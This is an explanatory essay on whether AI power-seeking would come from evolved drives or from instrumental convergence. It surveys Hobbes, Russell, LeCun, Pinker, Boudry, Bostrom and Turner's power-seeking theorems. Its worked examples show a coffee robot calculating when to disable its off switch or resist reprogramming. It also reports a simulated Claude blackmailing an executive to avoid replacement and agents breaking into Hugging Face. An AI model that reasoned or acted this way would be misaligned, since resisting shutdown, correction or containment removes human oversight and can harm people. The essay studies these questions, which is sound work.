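# Human Status Motives and AI Power-Seeking: Evolved Drives or Means to Other Goals

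## Wanting power for itself and wanting it for something else

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including ones that affect other people and that they resist. People compete for power in governments, firms and families, and philosophers, psychologists and economists have explained why in different ways. One explanation is that people inherited a desire for standing and control because humans evolved in groups where high rank brought food, allies and mates. Another is that people want power because it helps them get other things. The disagreement now bears on artificial intelligence (AI) too, because an AI system has no ancestors who competed for mates but may have goals that power would serve.

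The same act can come from different motives. Suppose a woman runs for mayor. She may like the thought of deciding what happens to other people. She may want the town to look up to her. She may own a small business, resent official interference, and conclude that holding the office herself is the surest way to be left alone. Or she may want a lower speed limit outside the school and see no other way to get it. Her campaign could look the same in all four cases.

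*The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025), an experimental economics study, divides the attractions of office more finely. Some people want office for the outcomes, and they should be just as happy if someone else brings those outcomes about. A candidate who wants only the speed limit loses nothing if her rival wins and enacts it. Other attractions exist only for the person in charge. One is discretion, the range of outcomes from which she can choose for others. Another is recognition. She may enjoy knowing that the decision is hers, or enjoy other people knowing it. A member of Congress whose constituents recognise him, for example, may enjoy his position more than a bureaucrat nobody has heard of enjoys his. Gidseg separates these attractions from the wish to control one's own life. Outside the laboratory that is hard to do, because anyone who turns down a post that governs everyone will be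 governed by whoever takes it.

### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The ability to bring about outcomes, including outcomes for other people and against their resistance | A head teacher moves the start of the school day to eight o'clock although most parents object |
| Power-seeking behaviour | Action that tends to increase an agent's power, whatever the motive behind it | A clerk volunteers to take charge of the office budget |
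| Rank | An individual's relative influence in a group, by whatever route it came | In a band of four, the drummer's choice of songs usually wins |
| Status | The respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give someone | Neighbours bring their worries to a retired nurse and follow her advice |
| Dominance | Rank that someone gains or keeps through force, threat or intimidation | A boy gets the back seat of the bus because the other children fear him |
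| Prestige | Rank that others freely give to someone whose skill, knowledge or help they value | A climbing club lets its best route-finder choose the route |
| Autonomy | Control over one's own affairs and freedom from interference by others | A plumber leaves a firm to work alone, with nobody above or below him |
| Terminal motive | A desire for something for its own sake (many researchers say "intrinsic") | Wanting to hear a favourite song |
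| Instrumental motive | A desire for something because it helps to get something else | Wanting a train ticket |

Power and status often go together, but either can exist without the other. In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) describe a supervisor who got his job through nepotism and can hire and fire subordinates who do not respect him. On their account, people defer to the powerful because they have to, but defer to those of high status willingly, usually in the hope of help or advice in return. Status also depends on the setting, so a woman may have a lot of it at work and little in her family. Anderson and colleagues define power more narrowly than the table does, as influence based on control over resources or the capacity to punish. On the table's broader definition, status is one source of power, since a person whose wishes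 others willingly follow can bring about a lot.

They also treat "status" and "prestige" as synonyms. It helps to use "status" for the respect and "prestige" for the rank that the respect produces, because prestige is then the clear opposite of dominance, the other of the two routes to rank in a theory by the anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White.

Wanting autonomy can lead a person towards power or away from it. It can lead a business owner to run for mayor, and it led some American pioneers to sell their farms and move further west as soon as settlement caught up with them.

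Terminal and instrumental motives form chains. A candidate for mayor might want the office to change the speed limit, want the speed limit changed to keep her son safe, and want his safety for its own sake. Power can be a means or an end in such a chain, and it is both if she also enjoys being mayor. These motives are hard to tell apart by ordinary observation. Power almost always brings its holder other benefits, so, as Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) point out in *Who wants Power?*, both kinds of motive show up together in people's behavior and survey answers. The difference should appear as the other benefits shrink. If they disappear, a person with purely instrumental motives has no reason to keep the position, while a person who values power itself still does.

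### Hobbes on the need for more

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined power as a means to other ends. A man's power, he wrote, is "his present means to obtain some future apparent good". This includes strength, prudence and eloquence, as well as riches, friends and reputation. People use the last three to acquire more of the same, so power tends to grow. Spending riches generously brings friends and servants, and a reputation for power attracts people who need protection.

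Hobbes ascribed to people in general a "desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death", which he explained by insecurity rather than greed. People want to be sure of satisfying their future desires as well as their present ones. Someone who would be content with what he has, and has enough to live well, may still be unable to keep it safe without getting more. Even kings, who have the most power, work to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad.

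In chapter 13, Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal in ability, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a trick or with the help of others. Equal ability gives them equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing and cannot share it become enemies. Each then has reason to distrust the other. The most reasonable protection is to act first, and to keep mastering others until nobody left is strong enough to be a danger. Hobbes thought this was no more than self-preservation requires.

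He added that some people take pleasure in conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others would gladly stay within modest bounds, but they could not survive for long among such people by defence alone, so they have to expand too. A minority who want conquest for its own sake can thus give everyone else an instrumental reason to pursue it. This reasoning applies to people who live without a common authority strong enough to restrain them all, and it is much weaker where such an authority exists.

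Hobbes wrote that people fight for gain, which he called competition, for safety, out of distrust, which he called "diffidence", and for reputation, which he called glory, even over things as small as a word or a smile. Gain and safety fit the instrumental account easily. Glory seems different, because it is a man's wish for others to value him as highly as he values himself. Yet Hobbes also counted a reputation for power as a form of power, and he observed that men hurt those who slight them partly as an example to others. A man who avenges an insult may care about the insult itself, or he may know that looking weak invites attack.

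### Bertrand Russell's test

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Power* (1938), also argued that people want power as a means to other things. A person who cannot satisfy a desire at once will want the ability to satisfy it. This is true of good desires as well as bad ones, so whoever loves his neighbour will want the power to make him happy. But Russell thought that some people want power as an end, and he distinguished them by how they choose their objectives. Someone who wants power as a means starts with some other desire and then wants the position that would fulfil it, whereas someone who wants power as an end picks objectives by their chance of success. In his example, one politician enters public life to see certain measures enacted, while another wants personal success and adopts whatever programme seems most likely to bring it.

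Bertrand Russell described Napoleon as indifferent to the French Revolution except as an opportunity, and noted that in his youth Napoleon had considered fighting for Corsica against France. Lenin, by contrast, served a purpose he believed was larger than himself and cared little for the luxury that power could have brought him.

To apply the test, an observer needs a case in which seeking power conflicts with pursuing the goal. If most voters dislike the lower speed limit, a candidate who wants the limit will keep it in her programme and risk defeat, or stand aside for someone with a better chance of passing it, while a candidate who wants the office will drop it. In a town where everybody favours the limit, both would support it, so an observer could not tell them apart. Even a hard choice can mislead, because a reformer who sacrifices one measure to win the power to pass ten others will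 look for a while like a careerist. Bertrand Russell recognised how easily a reformer can become a careerist. He described people who come to find it more futile to argue unsuccessfully for what they want than to argue successfully for what they do not want, such as a socialist who takes a post on a Conservative newspaper.

The test also fails to separate two of the candidate's four motives, because "personal success" may mean either power over others or their admiration. Bertrand Russell distinguished the two, remarking that the Prime Minister has more power than glory and the King more glory than power. He still thought they could count as one motive for most practical purposes, since the easiest way to obtain glory is usually to obtain power. Treating them as one may work for a study of statesmen, but not for a comparison with machines, which might have a use for power but not for admiration.

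Hobbes and Bertrand Russell both observed that people who have plenty of power go on to seek more. Hobbes attributed this mainly to insecurity. Russell counted power and glory among the "infinite" desires of man, unlike the desire for material comfort, which moderate means can satisfy. If insecurity is the whole cause, people should stop seeking more power once their position is safe, but if the desire has no limit, they should continue. Hobbes himself did not expect them always to stop. He wrote that once kings have made themselves secure, some turn to ease and pleasure, and others seek fame from new conquest.

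### Why a motive exists and what a person wants

People can want rank for itself, rather than as a means to reproduction, even if the desire for rank evolved because rank helped people to reproduce. Biologists call an explanation of why a behaviour exists ultimate and an explanation of how it works proximate. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, argue that a proper understanding needs both. The reproductive benefit of rank belongs to the ultimate explanation, and a person's motives belong to the proximate one. Similarly, people like sweetness because sweet foods kept their ancestors alive and fertile, but a man who stirs a calorie-free sweetener into his coffee wants the sweetness for itself.

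*Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, a paper on how evolution shapes choices, helps explain why selection works through such nearby desires. Selection operates without direction and over longer periods than any one life. Organisms also keep meeting situations for which it could not have specified a response in advance, and gathering and processing information takes resources. The paper compares selection to a principal who can reach a goal only through agents under indirect control, though it warns that selection is not really an agent. For example, a shop owner who cannot watch the till may pay her manager a commission on sales. She wants profit and he wants the commission, but his efforts to earn it usually serve her goal.

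In *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives*, Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues (2019) distinguish a desire to coerce others, a desire to be admired, and a desire to take responsibility for a group and direct it towards a common goal. They illustrate the corresponding kinds of power with Stalin, Stephen Hawking and Angela Merkel. They propose that each desire evolved because the rank it led to aided survival and reproduction, and that each is now "functionally autonomous", meaning that people pursue its object without any further aim. The evolutionary claim is partly inference, because most of the studies linking dominance to reproductive success, as they acknowledge, cover only male monkeys and men.

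So a desire can have evolved because it aided reproduction and still be terminal for the person who has it. A terminal desire also need not have evolved as one. Bertrand Russell thought that people were sure to develop a love of power for its own sake during an active career, whatever had led them to begin it. The woman who became mayor to get a speed limit may, after twenty years, be unable to imagine giving up the office. Russell did not think this love of power harmful in itself, provided that the person's other purpose stayed strong enough for power to feel unsatisfying without it.

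### The question for AI

Human history may be a poor guide to AI systems if people seek power mainly out of an evolved desire for status and control, because AI systems have a different origin. But if people seek power mainly as a reasoned means to other goals, an AI system with its own goals could have the same reasons to seek it. There are three positions in the debate. On the evolved-drive view, the desire for power is a product of human evolution, and AI lacks it. On the useful-means view, AI could seek power without this desire, because power helps with almost any goal, a thesis called instrumental convergence. On the trained-drive view, selection among AI systems, or training that rewards them for gaining control, could also create a desire for power. These positions are partly compatible. An AI system might have no desire to rule or be admired, consistent with the evolved-drive view,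 and still seek power because it helps with another goal, as a candidate might run for office only to introduce a speed limit.

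## The view that the desire for power evolved and AI lacks it

In 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun wrote a short case for the evolved-drive view, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, for Scientific American. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He and Zador were answering a fear familiar from films, that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive, including taking control of humanity. Their argument has four steps:

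1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. It provides the means and not the goal, so it "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do".
2. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which built an instinct for survival into even the simplest organisms. Among our primate ancestors intelligence was also the key to social dominance, and for that reason people tend to assume that the two go together.
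3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct.
4. An AI system therefore has no drive to survive or dominate unless somebody builds one in, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

Zador and LeCun expected people to use AI as a weapon and many workers to lose their jobs to it. They thought that talk of robot overlords distracted from both dangers.

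### Elephants, orangutans and clever subordinates

Zador and LeCun suggested that if humans had descended from elephants or orangutans, they might associate intelligence with cooperation rather than dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies or a ruling matriarch. The males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, though the males sometimes fight over access to them. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence, but a few observations of animals are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

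The elephant example supports the first step of the argument. Males and females of the same species presumably differ little in intelligence, yet only male elephants fight for rank, so intelligence alone cannot explain the fighting. An inherited urge could explain it, but so could the males' greater gain from winning, and this comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Zador and LeCun added that the people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest. They cited no study. LeCun has since repeated the point. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reported a post in which he predicted that AI would surpass humans in every domain but that humans would remain the "apex species". Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* quoted another post, in which he observed that political, business and military leaders often have staff smarter than they are, and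 asked why anyone should feel threatened by leading smarter machines. He wrote that evolution gave humans drives for both dominance and submission, whereas AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate".

This is a stronger claim than the 2019 article's, which held that a machine was safe because it lacked a drive, because it requires engineers to install a drive to submit that works. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objected that nobody knows how to build a reliably submissive assistant, and that dictators often start out on someone else's staff. The comparison with human staff is also loose, since salary, career and the law influence a clever adviser as well as any inclination to submit.

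### Pinker on projection

The psychologist Steven Pinker has offered an explanation for the fear of AI tyrants. Stories about them "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", he wrote in a passage quoted at the head of his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. Pinker attributed history's megalomaniac despots to natural selection acting on testosterone-sensitive brain circuits in one species of primate, and saw no reason to expect the same of intelligent systems in general. He cited women as an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without any urge to become ruthless conquistadors.

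Amanda Gefter made a related charge in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). She cited, among other examples, a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a human online to solve a visual puzzle and falsely denied being a robot. Gefter called it "wildly misleading" and thought that stories of AI acquiring a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

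Pinker's joke, like the elephant example, holds intelligence roughly constant and varies the desire to conquer. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes it with approval in an essay for Human Progress, but concedes in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and will not let others tamper with their life goals. People who worry about AI are worried about those two traits, because a system that had them would resist being switched off or retrained even if it had no desire to conquer.

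### Boudry on conditional goals

Boudry's essay, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, is mainly about a possibility that Zador and LeCun's article does not consider, that an AI system might protect itself or gain control because doing so would help with some other task. HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills crew members after they decide to disconnect it. Boudry thinks the case for a real HAL depends on an ambiguity in the word "goal". An animal keeps its goals in every situation, and since natural selection shaped them all, staying alive comes before nearly everything else. A chess program has a goal only in the loose sense that it chooses moves that improve its chances in one game, and it will not resist if someone unplugs it just before checkmate.

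In another essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry wrote more generally that evolved creatures have bundles of non-negotiable drives attached to a sense of self, while programmed systems have narrow targets that depend on the context. He added that nothing is at stake for an AI system when it appears to deceive someone. A gene that helps an animal deceive becomes more common if the deception succeeds, but a language model's future, once it is in use, does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

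Boudry recommends that designers make goals conditional, so that each goal applies only while the system is running and is always subject to further instructions. For example, a program told to keep a warehouse stocked forever would fail if the manager switched it off, so it would have a reason to stop her. It would not have that reason if it were told to keep the warehouse stocked only until she said otherwise, because being switched off would not count as failure. The argument that an AI would seek power as a means to its goals is much weaker when those goals are conditional.

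But this is advice to designers, and the developers of today's leading systems do not write goals into them directly. They train a large language model on a vast body of human writing, then adjust its behaviour by rewarding some outputs over others. A 2026 blog post, *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, quotes LeCun as calling these models "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who produced their training text. He would replace them with systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within fixed guardrails. *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of one of his talks, records that he expects such systems to be safe by construction and compares the risk to that of flying. If LeCun is right about both kinds of system, his reassurance applies mainly to machines that companies have not yet built.

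Imitation also complicates the third step of Zador and LeCun's argument. AI systems did not evolve, but they learned from the writing of people who did. Boudry discusses a simulation in which the model Claude, playing an email agent about to be replaced, threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Boudry reads this as role-play by a model with no wish to survive. The scenario pointed heavily towards blackmail, and Claude continued the story as scheming humans in its training text would have done. He still thought this capacity for imitation was reason enough not to give current agents unrestricted use of email and bank accounts.

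Boudry accepts one more exception, and reports that Pinker does too. If AI systems had to compete, unsupervised, in a Darwinian contest of variation and selection, the survivors would probably resist being switched off. Boudry thinks present development is closer to the domestication of dogs, because humans decide which systems to keep and favour friendly and obedient ones. He would ban AI systems that can copy themselves, since these could escape human control and evolve by natural selection.

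### LeCun and Pinker in 2026

Neither LeCun nor Pinker has changed his position. In October 2026 LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. When she asked about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, he blamed badly designed "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". On his account, the break-in required no urge to dominate, which supports the claim that AI lacks one. But the incident makes it harder to infer from this claim that AI will not take control of things it was never meant to control. Agents that break into another company's systems during an assigned task are behaving as the useful-means view predicts.

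Later that month in Seoul, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, as Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026) reported for the Korean site iNews24. He also said that AI improves gradually, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take charge. These arguments depend on the limits of AI's abilities, so they weaken as the systems improve, and LeCun expects them to improve. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said he had no doubt that machines would one day match human intelligence in every domain. He said people would still direct their work, as a professor directs doctoral students, and "we will still be their boss". In the long run, his confidence therefore has to depend on the machines' goals and how people build them.

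Pinker (2026) restated his view in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, addressed to the psychiatrist and blogger who had challenged him to a public debate. He stood by his description of most AI doom scenarios as "preposterous", including the one in which a machine consumes human bodies to make paperclips. He argued in part that people wrongly treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can grow without limit, when any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of models has been better than the last across many tasks at once, and that nobody has a convincing reason to expect progress to stop at the human level. This disagreement is about how capable AI will become, and resolving it would not settle what AI will be inclined to do. The two are closer on policy.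 Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange, noted that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

Pinker's longer answer in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), recalls the scepticism of his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and opens with a passage from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In the passage, an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases because people have become "too much of an impediment". The AI shows no interest in ruling people or being looked up to, so Pinker's diagnosis of alpha-male projection does not fit its motive, though the scenario may well be far-fetched. A reader of an earlier debate, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, had made much the same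 complaint about his phrase "alpha-male lust for domination".

### The orangutan argument

LeCun has given one argument that does address power as a means to other goals, in a 2019 online exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell had argued that even a robot built only to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. LeCun replied that designers would include safeguards, as car makers include brakes. He then claimed that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and asked how else one could explain why orangutans do not try to dominate.

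The reasoning seems to be as follows. Orangutans are intelligent, and they have goals, such as food and safety, that power might serve. If intelligent agents strongly tended to seek power as a means, orangutans would seek it. They do not, so the tendency must be weak, and a built-in drive that orangutans lack must make chimpanzees and humans compete for rank.

The argument from orangutans works only if an orangutan would gain something by dominating others. Orangutans spend most of their lives alone, so they have hardly anyone to command, and deference from a neighbour they seldom meet would not get them more fruit. Purely instrumental reasoning would therefore also lead them to leave each other alone. The evolved-drive view predicts the same behaviour, because natural selection would not have favoured a drive for rank in an animal with so little use for it. Male orangutans do fight over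 females, but both views can explain this, since winning brings a benefit and selection could have produced an urge to fight.

A better test would be an intelligent animal that lacks a drive for rank, could gain a lot from rank, and can work that out. Female elephants come closer than orangutans because they live in groups, but they would support LeCun's view only if they stood to gain something by dominating the others.

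Evidence about the strength of instrumental motives is easier to get from people, and it does not support LeCun's view. One commenter on *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* pointed out that humans have no instinct to poison ants and mostly take no pleasure in it, yet do it very effectively when ants get into the house. LeCun himself relied on instrumental motives in the 2019 exchange when he explained that laws make people behave by giving them subgoals, such as not stealing, which they adopt to avoid punishment. If such subgoals can keep most of a society from theft, they are not negligible, even if inborn desires are often stronger.

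### What the view needs to be true

The claim that AI lacks the human drive for power requires that:

- **The drive came from natural selection and does not come with intelligence.** The differences between male and female elephants support this, and few of the view's critics dispute it.
- **Nothing in the making of AI does the work that natural selection did.** Boudry's comparison with domestication is a reason to think so, but it depends on developers selecting for obedience and actually getting it.
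- **Nobody builds the drive in.** LeCun thinks that doing so would be stupid, which does not rule out that someone will.

The further claim that human history is therefore a poor guide to AI also requires that:

- **People seek power mainly because of this drive.** Another commenter on the LessWrong post, who had run several companies, wrote that he had never wanted to dominate anyone and had only wanted to do a good job for the shareholders. If most ambitious people are like him, their behaviour is relevant to an AI system that also has a job to do.
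- **AI systems will have little use for power as a means.** Either their goals must stay as limited and revocable as Boudry recommends, or their safeguards must hold when more control would help them to finish a task.

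## The view that power is useful for almost any goal

On the useful-means view, an AI system would often do better at its goal, whatever that goal is, with more time, money, information and freedom from interference, and a system that plans well would notice this. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument in 2008 using the example of a chess-playing robot. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the text of his talk, he warned that even this robot would resist being turned off unless its makers designed it very carefully. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the argument to a single step, that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on because it can't play while it is off.

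Most goals require materials, energy or computing time, and having more of these usually allows a better result. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro therefore predicted that rational systems with very different goals would all try to acquire resources. He called such shared subgoals "drives", meaning tendencies that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts them.

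The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that takes willpower to resist. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly all their goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Power is not on the list, but the philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that most of the items are ways of having or gaining it.

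Bostrom attributed much of people's drive to accumulate more than they need to live on to social motives, such as gaining status, mates, friends and influence. This seems to support the evolved-drive view, but he thought it didn't justify concluding that an AI system with nobody to impress would be content with enough computing power to run itself. The value of resources depends on what their owner can do with them, and a very advanced system could turn matter and energy into almost anything it wanted, including backups and defences. If he is right, AI might accumulate resources even though it may lack the social motives that largely explain why people do. He added that an agent without easy ways to acquire or use resources might not find them worth pursuing, and that rivals of similar strength might have taken them already.

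### Useful, pursued, and pursued without limit

Bostrom's thesis moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates these and adds a stronger claim that warnings about an AI catastrophe require:

- Power would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
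- A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- They will probably pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. So power can be useful to someone who never pursues it, and many people who pursue some power, such as by asking for a promotion, have no interest in ruling the world.

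Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that whether power is useful for almost any goal depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, which Bostrom's argument leaves unexplained. But most of the disagreement is about whether agents will pursue power, and how much.

### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell tried to show, in one fully specified case, that a robot would pursue power because it was useful for its goal. In the 2019 exchange *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. Russell said the robot will press the button however small the risk of being switched off, with "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully" as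 its motive.

In a milder version, the robot can only disable its own off switch. It gets a reward of 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it does not. There is a 1% chance that someone switches it off first. Disabling the switch removes that risk, but the effort reduces the robot's reward by c.

| What the robot does | Chance of delivering the coffee | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 99% | 0.99 |
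| Disables the switch | 100% | 1 − c |

The robot disables the switch whenever 1 − c is more than 0.99, that is, when c is below 0.01. If the chance of being switched off were 5%, it would do so whenever c was below 0.05. The robot gets no reward for surviving or for having power over people. But the calculation assumes the robot knows about the switch, knows how to disable it, and cares only about coffee and effort.

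LeCun replied that the robot's interest in survival disappears once it has brought the coffee. He is right about the example, since the robot has no more reward to gain after the delivery and so would not accept even a tiny penalty to stay on. But people are most likely to want to stop a robot while it is working, when they can see it doing something wrong. Many robots would also have standing jobs. Suppose this one gets a reward of 1 for each coffee and has 100 mornings ahead of it, with a 1% chance each morning that someone switches it off for good before it delivers. It can expect to deliver about 63 coffees if it leaves the switch alone and 100 if it disables the switch on the first day, so it would accept any penalty below about 37 for disabling it.

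A robot may also be unsure whether it has finished. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recount them and then check the count, as long as this had any chance of helping and it had no better use for the resources. LeCun's reply works for a robot that does one short job and can tell when it is done. Such a job is close to the kind of conditional goal that Boudry recommends.

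The safeguards that LeCun compared to a car's brakes would be extra terms in the robot's objective. Suppose its designers subtract a penalty k whenever it disables its switch. The robot now does so only if c + k is below 0.01, so a penalty of 0.01 is enough to prevent it. That penalty would be too small if the chance of being switched off rose to 30%, or if the robot had 100 mornings ahead of it. The designers could make the penalty enormous, but it would still cover only the actions they had thought to describe. A robot with a large penalty for touching the switch might lock the kitchen door instead. Richard Mallah, another participant in the 2019 exchange, thought more generally that there were too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies would want to sell AI before they had got it right.

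Stuart Russell answered that people put the wrong objectives into powerful systems all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, as an example of how people notice a bad objective and fix it. Russell thought the example supported his side, because a platform connected to billions of people had been running on the wrong objective until then. LeCun concluded that objectives must be easy to update. This is sensible, but an update can stop the robot from delivering the coffee, just as the off switch can. If there is a 1% chance that someone will reprogram the robot to sweep the floor before it has delivered the coffee, it has the same reason to prevent that as to prevent being switched off.

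Russell's remedy was to leave machines uncertain about what people want instead of giving them fixed objectives. Suppose the robot believes that people will switch it off only if fetching the coffee would do harm, and it values a harmful delivery at −1. Leaving the switch alone still gives it 0.99. Disabling the switch gives it 0.99 − 0.01 − c, or 0.98 − c, where c is the value lost in disabling it. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone even if c is zero. The remedy depends on the robot continuing to believe that people have good reasons for switching it off.

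Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous because they retaliate. If r is the probability that people would destroy an attacking robot before it delivered the coffee, the expected value of attacking is 1 − r − c. A robot with a 1% risk of being switched off attacks only if r + c is below 0.01, so even a 2% chance of being destroyed would deter it. Zador compared the killer robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, a valid but unnatural solution. He seems right that violence would usually be a poor way to protect a cup of coffee. However, the threat of retaliation deters the robot less when it is more likely to be switched off anyway. If the robot is 90% sure that someone is about to switch it off, it gains by attacking if r + c is below 0.9.

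Retaliation also does not stop a robot that protects itself without hurting anyone. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. LeCun proposed a second line of defence, machines built solely to neutralise dangerous ones, which would raise r in the example. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summing up the 2019 exchange, suspected that Russell worried about these machines because they would carry weapons and might also have faulty objectives.

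Bengio thought the main disagreement was over whether people can close the gap between the goals they give machines and what they actually want. He guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell would not. The two sides were closer than they sounded. LeCun did not dispute that a robot whose only objective was to fetch coffee would protect itself, but he denied that anyone competent would build one, and he thought instrumental motives were weak in any case.

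LeCun's reply that essentially no AI system was autonomous is now outdated. He reasoned that engineers trained each system in advance and that it then carried out its task without regard to any objective. Developers now build agents of the kind Tarsney describes, which take a goal in ordinary language, plan how to achieve it, and act on the plan.

### How many goals make power worth seeking?

Alexander Turner, who was trying to prove a theorem about instrumental convergence at the time of the exchange, later called the exchange confused. He thought the participants should have specified an environment and a set of beliefs about what the machine's objective might be, then debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a machine learns to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) took up the first question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They found that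 in many environments most goals are easier to achieve from a position with more options, so the best policy for most goals is to move to such a position. Shutdown leaves an agent with no options, so the best policy for most goals also avoids shutdown.

A small decision tree shows why. A robot stands at a junction. If it goes left, it switches off for good. If it goes right, it enters a hallway and can settle in either the kitchen or the garden. Only the place where it ends up matters, and the three places are worth 1, 2 and 3 to it in some order. There are six possible orders:

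| Off | Kitchen | Garden | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Going right is best in four cases out of six. If the hallway led to 99 rooms, going right would be best in 99% of cases, because each of the 100 places is equally likely to be the robot's favourite and only one is on the left. So going right is usually best even if the robot has no special interest in having options.

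The formal version uses a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. A reward function R assigns a number to every state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. V\*(s, γ) is the most discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s onwards if it acts as well as possible. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

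POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, over which it has no control, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose the reward for each place in the tree is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Being off then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The hallway has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

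Two theorems follow, which Thorstad (2026) restates in simplified form in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Let F(s) be the set of all patterns of future visits to states that an agent could bring about from state s. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the labels of some states turns every pattern in F(s′) into a pattern in F(s).

- If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥ POWER(s′, γ) for most reward functions, at any discount rate.
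- Suppose action a leads to a region that contains a copy of the region to which a′ leads, and the agent can enter these regions in no other way. Then a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal for most reward functions, at any discount rate.

"Most" has a technical meaning here. For any beliefs about which rewards the agent might have, at least as many ways of reassigning those rewards among the states favour the state or action with more options as favour the one with fewer. The result allows for ties, and some agents have no preference for options. If γ is 0, the robot at the junction cares only about its next state, so it is as likely to prefer being off as standing in the hallway.

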